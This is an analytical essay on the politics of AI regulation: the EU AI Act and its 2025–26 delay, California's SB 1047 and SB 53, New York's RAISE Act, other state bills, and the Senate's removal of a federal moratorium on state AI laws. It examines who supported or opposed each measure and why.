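Smaller technology companies were divided. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, wanted binding rules for the makers of the largest models. Its members mostly build products on other companies' models, and they feared that the whole burden of compliance would fall on them if the makers had no duties. In California the next year, investors in start-ups that also built on other companies' models campaigned against SB 1047, a bill to regulate the makers. The most likely reason for the difference is that the EU was going to regulate many of these products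 anyway, so European firms gained from sharing the duties with the makers. Californian firms that only used a model had no duties to share under SB 1047. To predict a company's side, a forecaster would have needed to know the rest of the law as well as the company's place in the industry.

The three governments' proposal alarmed many researchers, and a group of AI experts warned Germany in an open letter that leaving out foundation models would be a historic failure. Parliament's negotiators refused to accept codes of conduct alone. The Commission then offered a text that kept the tiers but weakened the requirements.

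### What the trilogue settled

The last round of talks began on December 6, 2023, and ended in a deal late on December 8. It requires every maker of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. Makers of such models must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents.

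The three governments got a code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they are complying with the Act. But the Act's duties bind companies whether or not they sign the code, and the Commission can fine them, so Parliament won on the main question. Mistral probably benefited too, since its models at the time seem to have been below the threshold for systemic risk.

France was still dissatisfied. President Emmanuel Macron complained within days that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced, and French officials sought changes into January. But blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments, and Germany and Italy gave up their resistance. In late February 2024, a few weeks after the ambassadors' vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested in it. Some members of Parliament felt misled, because Mistral had presented itself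 as Europe's alternative to the American giants. The partnership would not have surprised a forecaster who had noticed that what Mistral asked for would have suited any developer of foundation models, including OpenAI.

### Whom the exemptions satisfied

In July 2023 a group including Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, and the software platform GitHub asked Parliament to protect open-source development. The final Act gave them part of what they wanted. A maker that publishes its model under a free and open license does not have to write the technical documentation or supply information to companies that build on the model. It must still respect copyright and summarize its training data, and the exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

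The EU exemption for open models suited universities, hobbyists and small companies, as well as Mistral while its open models stayed small. Meta gained much less, because the largest version of its Llama 3.1 was about four times the EU's threshold, though it fell below California's. Meta's license also required very large companies to ask its permission, and the Commission said in 2025 that licenses with such restrictions do not count as open. In California, critics had objected mainly to holding developers responsible for what strangers did with their models. The EU exemption relieves developers of paperwork but does not address that objection for the most powerful models, whose developers must still reduce risk.

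The other large exemption covers AI used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes, even when a private company supplies it. France was among the governments that pressed for this exemption, and it had a legal argument, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Defense companies also benefited. Digital-rights groups objected that a government could avoid the Act by describing surveillance as national security.

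The same groups lost part of a related fight over police use of live facial recognition. Parliament had voted to ban the technology in public places, but governments wanted to keep it. The final Act bans police from using it there, with exceptions that include searching for missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and pursuing suspects in serious crimes. As a result, some of the NGOs that had most wanted an AI law were among the sharpest critics of the final Act.

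### Who signed the code of practice

Independent experts drafted the code of practice over about a year, with comments from companies, NGOs and academics. The Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

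OpenAI and Google signed the code less than a year after opposing SB 1047, which also required safety protocols. Google said when it signed that the Act might slow down European AI. But the Act was already law, and companies that didn't follow the code had to prove compliance in some other way, probably under closer scrutiny. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a company favored regulation or would have supported the Act. Meta's refusal to sign is more useful to a forecaster because it probably meant accepting that scrutiny, and it matches the company's opposition in California.

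Signing the code brought companies only a limited benefit. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) notes that the code does not create a legal presumption that a company is complying. Only official technical standards can create one, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

### The campaign to delay the Act

In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend the main parts of the Act for two years. At about the same time, Mistral announced that it would sign the code of practice. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. But on November 19 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, under which the rules for high-risk uses might not apply until December 2027 instead of August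 2026 (Euronews, 2025).

The Commission had a practical reason for changing course. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies had missed their April 2025 deadline and then a second one in August. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the first of these standards appeared only in October 2026. Political pressure was also growing. In a 2024 report, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi had blamed regulation for Europe's weak competitiveness, and the day before the Commission published its proposal, France and Germany jointly called for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules. Either reason would have been enough to justify a delay, so it is hard to tell how much the companies' letter mattered.

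*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) describes where the main groups stood in March 2026. Industry groups generally welcomed the Commission's proposal, though telecom companies wanted a longer delay than it offered. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, wanted fixed dates for the rules to start, whereas the Commission had tied the start to when the standards were ready. Small companies consulted by the Commission asked more for guidance and simpler compliance than for changes to the law. Consumer groups, trade unions and digital-rights organizations opposed the delay or other parts of the plan. They particularly disliked letting companies decide that a system was not high-risk without entering it in a public database. The EU's data-protection authorities shared that objection but supported the proposal's general aim.

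In their negotiating positions, the Council and Parliament each gave both sides something. They adopted the fixed dates that the technology association had suggested: December 2, 2027, for most high-risk uses and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. They also restored a simplified form of registration.

They also added a ban that was not in the original proposal, on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. Spain wanted the ban after users of xAI's chatbot Grok had made large numbers of these images. Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported the idea, according to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Finland opposed new bans in the omnibus because arguing about them might delay it past August 2026, when the original rules would take effect. The ban probably made it easier for politicians who disliked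 deregulation to accept the package.

Negotiators found it harder to agree on AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery and medical devices. Several business organizations argued that those laws alone should apply to the AI. A European doctors' association warned that this could remove the Act's safeguards from medical AI. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the disagreement delayed a deal expected in late April. According to Niestadt, negotiators reached a deal on May 7 that spared machinery from overlapping rules.

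Parliament approved the amendments on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). About 65% of those voting were in favor, compared with 85% for the original Act in 2024, though an election had changed the membership since then. The abstentions are difficult to interpret because members could have abstained if they supported the new ban but disliked the delay, or if they thought the changes too timid. The Council gave its final approval at the end of June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

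### Who changed sides?

The Commission changed its position most clearly. It wrote the high-risk rules, promised in July 2025 not to pause them, and proposed postponing them that November. Businesses seem to have shifted too. In 2020 they told the Commission that mandatory rules on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight were important, and five years later many wanted to postpone those rules. But the organizations in the two cases were not all the same, and a company can think a requirement is important while objecting to it taking effect before the standards are ready.

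Digital-rights groups attacked the Act's loopholes in 2023 because they wanted a stricter law, and defended the Act in 2025 because the alternative on offer was weaker. Their goals had barely changed, but a dataset that recorded only whether each group supported "the AI bill" would show them switching sides. Mistral's goal didn't change either. It wanted lighter duties in both years, and it signed the code because the duties had become law.

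The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which nearly ended the negotiations in 2023, took effect on schedule in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine a company €15 million or up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules, even though these had been in the plan from the beginning. One reason may be that only a few companies make the most powerful models, while the high-risk rules affect employers, banks and manufacturers all over Europe, which are often in contact with their governments.

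### The Act in December 2026

The argument has shifted toward enforcement. The new ban on sexual deepfake tools took effect on December 2, 2026, and most high-risk rules are still a year away. The Commission's model-evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and funding of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and civil-society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

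The delay did not satisfy those who had wanted a lighter law. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only bought itself time. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that many businesses are also unhappy with the EU's wider effort to cut regulation, which they call slow, costly and complicated. They have reason to ask for more before December 2027, and if the remaining standards are late again, they can reuse the argument that worked in 2025.

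## Why did some later state AI bills become law while others fell?

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a smaller bill on frontier models also by Scott Wiener. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar bill that December, after making legislators agree to rewrite most of it. Broad bills about AI in hiring, lending and other high-stakes decisions did worse. Governors stopped them in Connecticut and Virginia, Texas legislators cut theirs down before passing it, and Colorado passed one and then retreated from it.

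### From SB 1047 to SB 53

When Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, it only stated an intent to legislate on frontier models. In late February he turned it into a short bill to protect whistleblowers and plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster. In July he added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, and in the last weeks of the session he cut some of what he had added. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on September 11, lists those late cuts. The committee's July analysis describes the bill before they were made.

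| | SB 1047 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Developers over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in revenue | Developers over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Before training | Safety protocol, security, ability to shut down | No duty | No duty |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Developer must explain its decision | Developer must summarize its risk assessment |
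| Shutdown | Required | Disclose whether it is possible | No duty |
| Safety plan | Publish, with redactions | Publish, with redactions | Publish, with redactions |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Same deadlines, fewer incidents |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees in safety roles |
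| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeats | $10 million | $1 million |

Under SB 53, a company writes its own safety plan, and the state can fine it for failing to publish the plan, breaking it or lying about it. For a model trained with $150 million of computing, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, down from $15 million under SB 1047. The law covers five Bay Area companies, which San Francisco Public Press valued at a combined total of nearly $5.7 trillion. SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. Its fines apply even if nobody is hurt, while SB 1047's civil penalties mostly required harm or an imminent threat.

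The late cuts also narrowed incident reporting. The July version of the bill would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, but the final law covers a theft only if it leads to death or injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Public Press that a thief with full control of a model could train away its safeguards. That risk is a good reason to want thefts reported before anyone is hurt.

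Knowing which group asked for which cut would be useful, but Wiener's office declined to tell the Public Press who had requested individual edits. His spokesman said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener negotiated with TechNet, a trade association.

### Who changed position

Well over 100 companies and organizations registered opposition to SB 1047; the Public Press counted 165. The Assembly committee listed nine opponents of SB 53, four of which would have accepted the bill with amendments, and more than 50 supporters. The full Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, after passing SB 1047 by 48 to 16. The Senate's final vote hardly changed, at 30–9 for SB 1047 and 29–8 for SB 53.

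The California Chamber of Commerce had said that no amount of fine-tuning could fix SB 1047, but by mid-July 2025 it and several technology associations had taken the milder position of "oppose unless amended" on SB 53. At that point SB 53 had no shutdown duty, pre-training duties or ban on release. These omissions seem to have softened the Chamber's opposition, since the larger fine was still under discussion and an audit requirement was about to be added. Wiener later dropped the audits and cut the fine, but the Chamber's position was still the same in September.

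The bill was last amended on September 5, and Anthropic endorsed it a few days later. In its letter, Anthropic praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. But SB 53 had never contained most of those mandates, so their absence doesn't explain why Anthropic waited until September. It may have wanted the late cuts, or just to see the final text. The endorsement came too late for Anthropic to be listed among the supporters in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), which staff verified on September 9. Anthropic does appear on the Assembly's list two days later.

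OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had all fought SB 1047, did not publicly oppose SB 53. In an August letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code of practice. The final law grants a small part of this request by allowing the state to accept equivalent federal rules for incident reports. After Newsom signed, Meta called the law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

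The companies had probably changed their minds less than their public silence suggests. Google and Meta belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which was one of the nine opponents. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that industry was still raising concerns about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws, but mostly in Wiener's office and not in newspapers. A forecaster who relied on public statements would have classed these companies as neutral, which was accurate about their stated positions but a poor guide to what they were asking for.

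Andreessen Horowitz did not soften its opposition. Its head of government affairs warned that SB 53 could squeeze out start-ups, Fortune (2025) reported, even though the law's main duties applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The Chamber and its allies objected that this threshold left out smaller companies that could also build dangerous models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They argued that the bill should depend on the model's risk, not the developer's size. This was an odd request from business groups, since it would extend the law to more businesses, and they may have hoped to slow the bill down. But the Chamber had made a similar argument about SB 1047, and Newsom's own experts agreed with it.

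Some critics of SB 1047 outside the industry also viewed SB 53 more favourably. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* called SB 53 a better first step than SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li had warned that SB 1047 would devastate open-source development. In a statement included in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), she and two colleagues said the new law moved California towards the principles they had recommended.

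### The text, the experts' report and the political climate

After his veto, Newsom had asked Li to co-lead a working group on frontier models with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Their June 2025 report recommended that companies disclose their safety practices, that the state collect incident reports, and that whistleblowers and outside evaluators have more protection. Transformer noted that the report said little about legal liability.

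The report at first made SB 53 stronger. Wiener added requirements for safety plans and incident reports only after the experts had published it, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report had given him the go-ahead. The bill's sponsors then matched each requirement to a passage in the report, while the Chamber quoted other passages against the bill. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) called the report a roadmap. Newsom had commissioned the report, so vetoing a bill that followed it would have been awkward for him.

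The report's advice can't explain the late cuts, however. The report emphasized independent evaluation, but the final bill dropped the audits. It also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, but Wiener added one and then raised it. On both points, someone's objections or interests outweighed the experts' advice.

The political climate had also changed. An attempt in Congress to block state AI laws had failed that summer, and Newsom, a likely presidential candidate, could present SB 53 as a contrast with Washington. Most of the companies it covered had recently signed the EU's code of practice, so they were going to write safety plans anyway. But AI regulation in general did poorly that year. MultiState (2025) counted 33 broad consumer-protection bills on AI across the states, compared with a dozen on AI safety, and found that the consumer bills failed to gain traction.

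These explanations are hard to separate because the bill, the report and the political climate all changed between the two decisions. The best available comparison is New York, where the governor had no report of her own but considered a stronger bill in the same year.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on June 12, 2025. The Senate voted 58–1, according to PolicyRisk, and the Assembly 119–22, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. Two Democrats, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, sponsored it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* shows that their bill kept more of SB 1047 than Wiener's SB 53 did. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, gave developers 72 hours to report incidents, and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million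 for repeat violations. It applied to companies that spent more than $100 million on computing, whatever their revenue.

In New York the governor can wait until the end of the year to act on a bill, and can sign it on condition that legislators amend it in the next session. The delay gave lobbyists six months to lobby Governor Hochul on the RAISE bill. After failing to stop it in the legislature, industry groups such as NetChoice and the American Innovators Network pressed her to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Google's parent company and Meta had concentrated their lobbying on bills like RAISE. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, had already called the bill "unworkable", according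 to *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*.

Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the American Innovators Network had spent almost $60,000 on Google advertisements and a similar amount on Facebook. The network's *PROTECT NEW YORK'S TECH ECONOMY* argued that the bill would hand the market to the largest companies and do little for the safety of children or consumers. The claim about the market is weak, since RAISE exempted any company that spent less than $100 million on computing. The claim about safety is fairer, because the bill was about catastrophes, though some of its most visible supporters were parents. More than 150 parents signed a letter to Hochul on December 12 that The Tech Oversight Project (2025) and ParentsTogether organized, and some of them had lost children to harms they blamed on AI.

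By then Hochul had sent the sponsors a draft that replaced the whole bill with text nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill if legislators refused, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They held out for about a week and recovered parts of their bill. The compromise, described in City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), kept the 72-hour deadline and requires companies to report an incident if they reasonably believe one has happened. Companies must also explain in detail how they handle risks, and New York gets a new office to oversee them. The sponsors lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and the threshold based on computing costs. The maximum fines fell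 to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

Hochul signed the original bill on December 19 based on this agreement and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The public campaign against RAISE mostly asked for a veto, so it is unclear who first proposed copying California. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology companies, thanked Hochul for bringing the two laws into line. Bores complained that some in the industry had been treating SB 53 as the upper limit for AI safety laws. The large developers had reason to prefer matching rules, because they had to comply with California's law from January 2026 anyway and the same rules in New York would cost them very little.

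This makes New York useful evidence about whether a bill's text affects its fate. In the same political climate, and without an expert report of her own, Hochul refused a bill much like SB 1047 and accepted one much like SB 53. But she could borrow a text that another Democratic governor had already approved and that companies had come to accept. If New York had acted first, she might have vetoed RAISE or signed a different bill.

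Later laws have gone further than California's version. In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028 (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). That September, California created a system for approving independent evaluators, though no company has to use one.

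### Bills on high-risk uses

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in May 2024, was the first broad state law on the use of AI in decisions about things such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. It required both the makers and the users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Users also had to assess a system's effects, tell people when AI was involved in a decision about them, and offer an appeal. Governor Jared Polis signed it reluctantly and urged legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 they postponed it to June 2026 because they couldn't agree on how to change it. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that legislators cut the law's scope significantly in 2026, and describes the year as a near-total collapse of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination.

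Connecticut's Senate passed a similar bill in 2024, but Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it and the House never voted. The same thing happened to a weaker version in 2025. In May 2026 legislators passed an omnibus law, HB 5222, that includes a pilot program in which the state picks up to five independent bodies to evaluate AI systems. That year Connecticut also adopted one part of the California and New York laws, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers, but not the risk assessments or incident reports.

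Virginia's HB 2094 passed narrowly in early 2025 with mostly Democratic votes. Republican Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March, arguing that it would burden businesses and that existing laws already covered discrimination. In April 2026, Virginia enacted a much more cautious law, HB 797, which has a state commission study whether independent evaluators would be useful.

The Republican who wrote Texas's law first proposed a bill similar to Colorado's. After business and free-market groups objected, he replaced it with HB 149, which dropped most duties on private companies. It bans a few practices, such as building AI with the intent to discriminate or to encourage suicide, and lets companies test products under relaxed rules. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. In *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan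 found that even bills like this one, which cover many industries, had become rare among new proposals.

Like the EU's high-risk rules, these bills affected employers and banks in every legislator's district, and most of those businesses were not already doing what the bills required. SB 53 covered a handful of companies and mostly required what they were already doing voluntarily.

States passed AI bills that each affected one industry or one kind of product, so the subject of AI alone didn't sink a bill. By July 2026, they had passed at least six new laws that year restricting how health insurers use AI, including in Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington, by Brennen's count. They had also passed 14 on companion chatbots. Federal pressure alone can't explain why the broad bills failed, because President Trump's order against state AI laws came in December 2025, after Lamont's threat,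 Youngkin's veto and Colorado's first delay.

### Governors who like the technology industry

In 2024, Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* described a rift between state legislators and "tech-friendly governors", naming Polis, Lamont and Newsom. A forecaster could have noticed early that these governors were tech-friendly, because Polis had founded internet companies, Lamont had founded a cable television company, and Newsom had spent years praising Silicon Valley. Youngkin, who used to run an investment firm, also fits the description.

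A governor of any background also has to answer for the state's economy. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the industry group Chamber of Progress, told Pluribus News that Newsom saw technology as a "crown jewel" of California's economy.

But most of these governors also signed AI laws. Newsom signed SB 53, Polis signed the broadest law of all, and Connecticut got its omnibus law while Lamont was in office. A governor's friendliness to the industry is therefore a better predictor of how much of a bill will survive than of whether there will be a law. The label is also easy to misuse, since a governor can be called industry-friendly for vetoing the same bill whose fate the label is supposed to predict.

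| Bill | Main duties | Supporters | Opponents | Governor | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish safety plans, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Safety groups, unions, child-safety groups, Anthropic | Chamber of Commerce, technology associations, Andreessen Horowitz | Newsom helped to shape it | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As passed: also a ban on unsafe releases, and larger fines | Parents, safety groups | NetChoice, American Innovators Network, AI Alliance | Hochul demanded a rewrite | Signed and narrowed; takes effect in January 2027 |
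| Colorado SB 24-205 | Prevent discrimination, assess effects, offer appeals | Consumer groups, unions | Start-ups, business groups | Polis signed reluctantly | Delayed, then scaled back |
| Connecticut's 2024 bill | Similar to Colorado's | Senate Democrats | Business groups | Lamont threatened a veto | Died; a different omnibus law passed in 2026 |
| Virginia HB 2094 | Similar to Colorado's, somewhat narrower | Mostly Democratic legislators | Technology and business groups | Youngkin vetoed it | Dead; the state is studying independent evaluation |
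| Texas HB 149 | Bans on a few intentional misuses | Legislators of both parties | Business and free-market groups, mainly to the first draft | Abbott signed | In force since January 2026 |

Most bills in the table fit the rule that a governor will sign a bill if it affects few companies or requires little of them. SB 1047 doesn't quite fit, because it affected few companies but required a lot of them, and neither does Illinois's audit law, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed. Colorado's law is a clear exception, although legislators later scaled it back. With so few bills, it is easy to find a rule afterwards that fits most of them. The bills also aren't independent cases. Connecticut's and Virginia's bills and the first Texas draft had much in common with Colorado's law, and New York copied California's, so one state's choice partly explains the next one's.

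Botero and Zweifel-Keegan list six states that introduced bills on frontier models in 2026: Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. The Massachusetts bill reproduced California's text. By July, according to Brennen, only Illinois was about to enact one. A forecaster who had learned from well-known bills like SB 53 and RAISE that modest safety bills become law would have been wrong about most of these states, where no governor had to veto a bill.

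## Why did left and right unite against blocking state AI laws?

While states were writing AI laws, technology companies and their allies were asking the federal government to override them. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a moratorium, a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. About six weeks later the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Its opponents ranged from Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, to Steve Bannon, a nationalist broadcaster and former adviser to President Trump. They disagreed about most other subjects and about much of what an AI law should contain, but the moratorium threatened something each of them wanted to keep.

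### What the companies asked for

Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* traces the idea of blocking state AI laws to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that opposed SB 1047. Thierer proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024, while that bill was moving through the California Senate. That December, a bipartisan House task force suggested combining preemption with a strong federal standard. Two months later, its co-chair, California Republican Jay Obernolte, told a conference that Congress could not "preempt something with nothing".

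In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and several companies used their comments to request federal preemption of state AI laws. OpenAI wanted a "purely voluntary" national framework in place of state laws. Google asked for a national framework focused on security and innovation, Meta wanted to override state laws that conflicted with the administration's agenda, and Andreessen Horowitz wanted to block state restrictions on developing models. The trade association TechNet suggested a moratorium on state laws about frontier models until national standards existed. Amazon complained about a patchwork of state rules without asking for preemption, and Microsoft and Anthropic did not raise the subject.

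The House version went further than TechNet's, covering nearly every kind of AI without setting a federal standard. A technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the House version was a "fluke" from Andreessen Horowitz, and that the larger companies wanted the same thing but feared looking greedy. The lobbyist may have been shifting the blame, but the written requests were consistent with this account. Once the moratorium had a chance of passing, a lobbyist working for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft pushed for it, so a forecaster who relied on the written requests would have been wrong about Microsoft.

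Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The New York Times* that it was "far too blunt an instrument", since it would stop states from acting and put no national policy in place. But Anthropic belonged to TechNet, a trade association that had proposed a milder version of the moratorium.

### From the House to the Senate

House Republicans put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's main tax and spending bill, which they planned to pass through reconciliation. This procedure lets the Senate pass budget bills with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Republicans held 53 seats, so reconciliation was their only realistic way to pass the moratorium without Democratic votes.

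The House passed the bill containing the moratorium by a single vote. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no if she had. Her voting no would have defeated the bill, though party leaders would probably have dropped the moratorium to win her back.

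The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions out of a reconciliation bill unless they affect the budget enough. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who championed the moratorium in the Senate, therefore made it a condition of federal funding. States could get a share of $500 million in new broadband funds if they stopped enforcing their AI laws. A state that took the money and broke the condition also risked losing its share of an existing $42.5 billion program. Many insiders still expected the Senate parliamentarian, who interprets the rules, to reject the provision. She let it stay, which shocked even a lobbyist working against it.

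Cruz's design put the most pressure on poor, rural states, many of which vote Republican. According to Obsolete, Montana's share of the broadband program equalled 22% of its state budget, compared with 0.3% for New York. New York, whose legislature had just passed the RAISE Act on frontier models, could easily have refused the new money.

In late June, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and a former press secretary to Trump, and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders. They praised the rest of the bill and Trump's goal of American dominance in AI, but would not support taking away states' power to protect their citizens. The letter gave Republican senators a way to oppose the moratorium while remaining loyal to the president.

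The Senate's 47 Democrats were likely to vote together, so opponents needed four Republicans to strip the moratorium from the bill. Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin opposed it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had also asked the party's leader to remove it, and Cruz tried to win her over. Their compromise cut the moratorium to five years. It also exempted state laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. But a law would lose its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so companies could have challenged many of the laws Blackburn wanted to save.

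Outraged activists, including Bannon, contacted Blackburn's office, and she abandoned the deal in less than 24 hours. Few people expected her to. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that its own writer had responded to the deal by scolding AI safety advocates for losing every major policy fight. Early on July 1, Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. It passed 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. The 99 included senators, such as Cruz, who had wanted the moratorium but knew they had lost.

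### What each group wanted to protect

The moratorium covered so many laws that even people who cared about only one of them opposed it. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted more than 200 state laws that Congress would probably have overridden. A bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general warned that the affected laws included ones on deepfakes, automated phone scams and algorithms that set rents. Demand Progress, a progressive group that works on technology policy, organized more than 140 other civil-society groups against the moratorium.

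Child safety appealed to both parties. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that she wanted light regulation to avoid slowing innovation, but Texas had just passed a law to protect children from AI. If that law had been blocked, she could not have tried again until 2027, because the Texas legislature meets only every two years. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, also pointed to child-safety rules he had signed.

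In 2024, Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act, which bars people from using AI to copy a musician's voice without permission. Country music is a large industry in Blackburn's state, which helps explain why her compromise with Cruz exempted laws protecting voices. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA had similar reasons to oppose the moratorium. Other unions wanted states to be able to limit what employers do with AI. The Teamsters, for example, were campaigning for state laws requiring a human driver in automated trucks.

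Some religious conservatives object to AI itself. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that urges caution about AI, told Woolf that many on the right believe God made humans in his image and nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, called it blasphemous to try to build something greater than the human mind. Beliefs like these probably explain distrust of AI companies better than they explain opposition to the moratorium. A group of Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 asked for caution but said they wanted AI development to accelerate, as long as it was done responsibly.

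Groups worried about AI catastrophe opposed the moratorium because only the states were regulating frontier models in the US. The Future of Life Institute lobbied against it, as did Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a bipartisan group that wants safeguards on AI. Greene combined this objection with states' rights. She wrote that she would not vote for "the development of skynet" by destroying federalism, referring to the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

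Democrats opposed the rest of Trump's bill, so they gave up nothing by voting to remove the moratorium. A political consultant who advised the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that the industry had miscalculated by using this bill. Nancy Pelosi and other prominent Democrats had helped defeat SB 1047 in 2024, but national Democrats found it harder to side with the industry against any AI regulation when Cruz was the moratorium's most visible supporter and the bill carried Trump's agenda. Their unity in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a different preemption bill.

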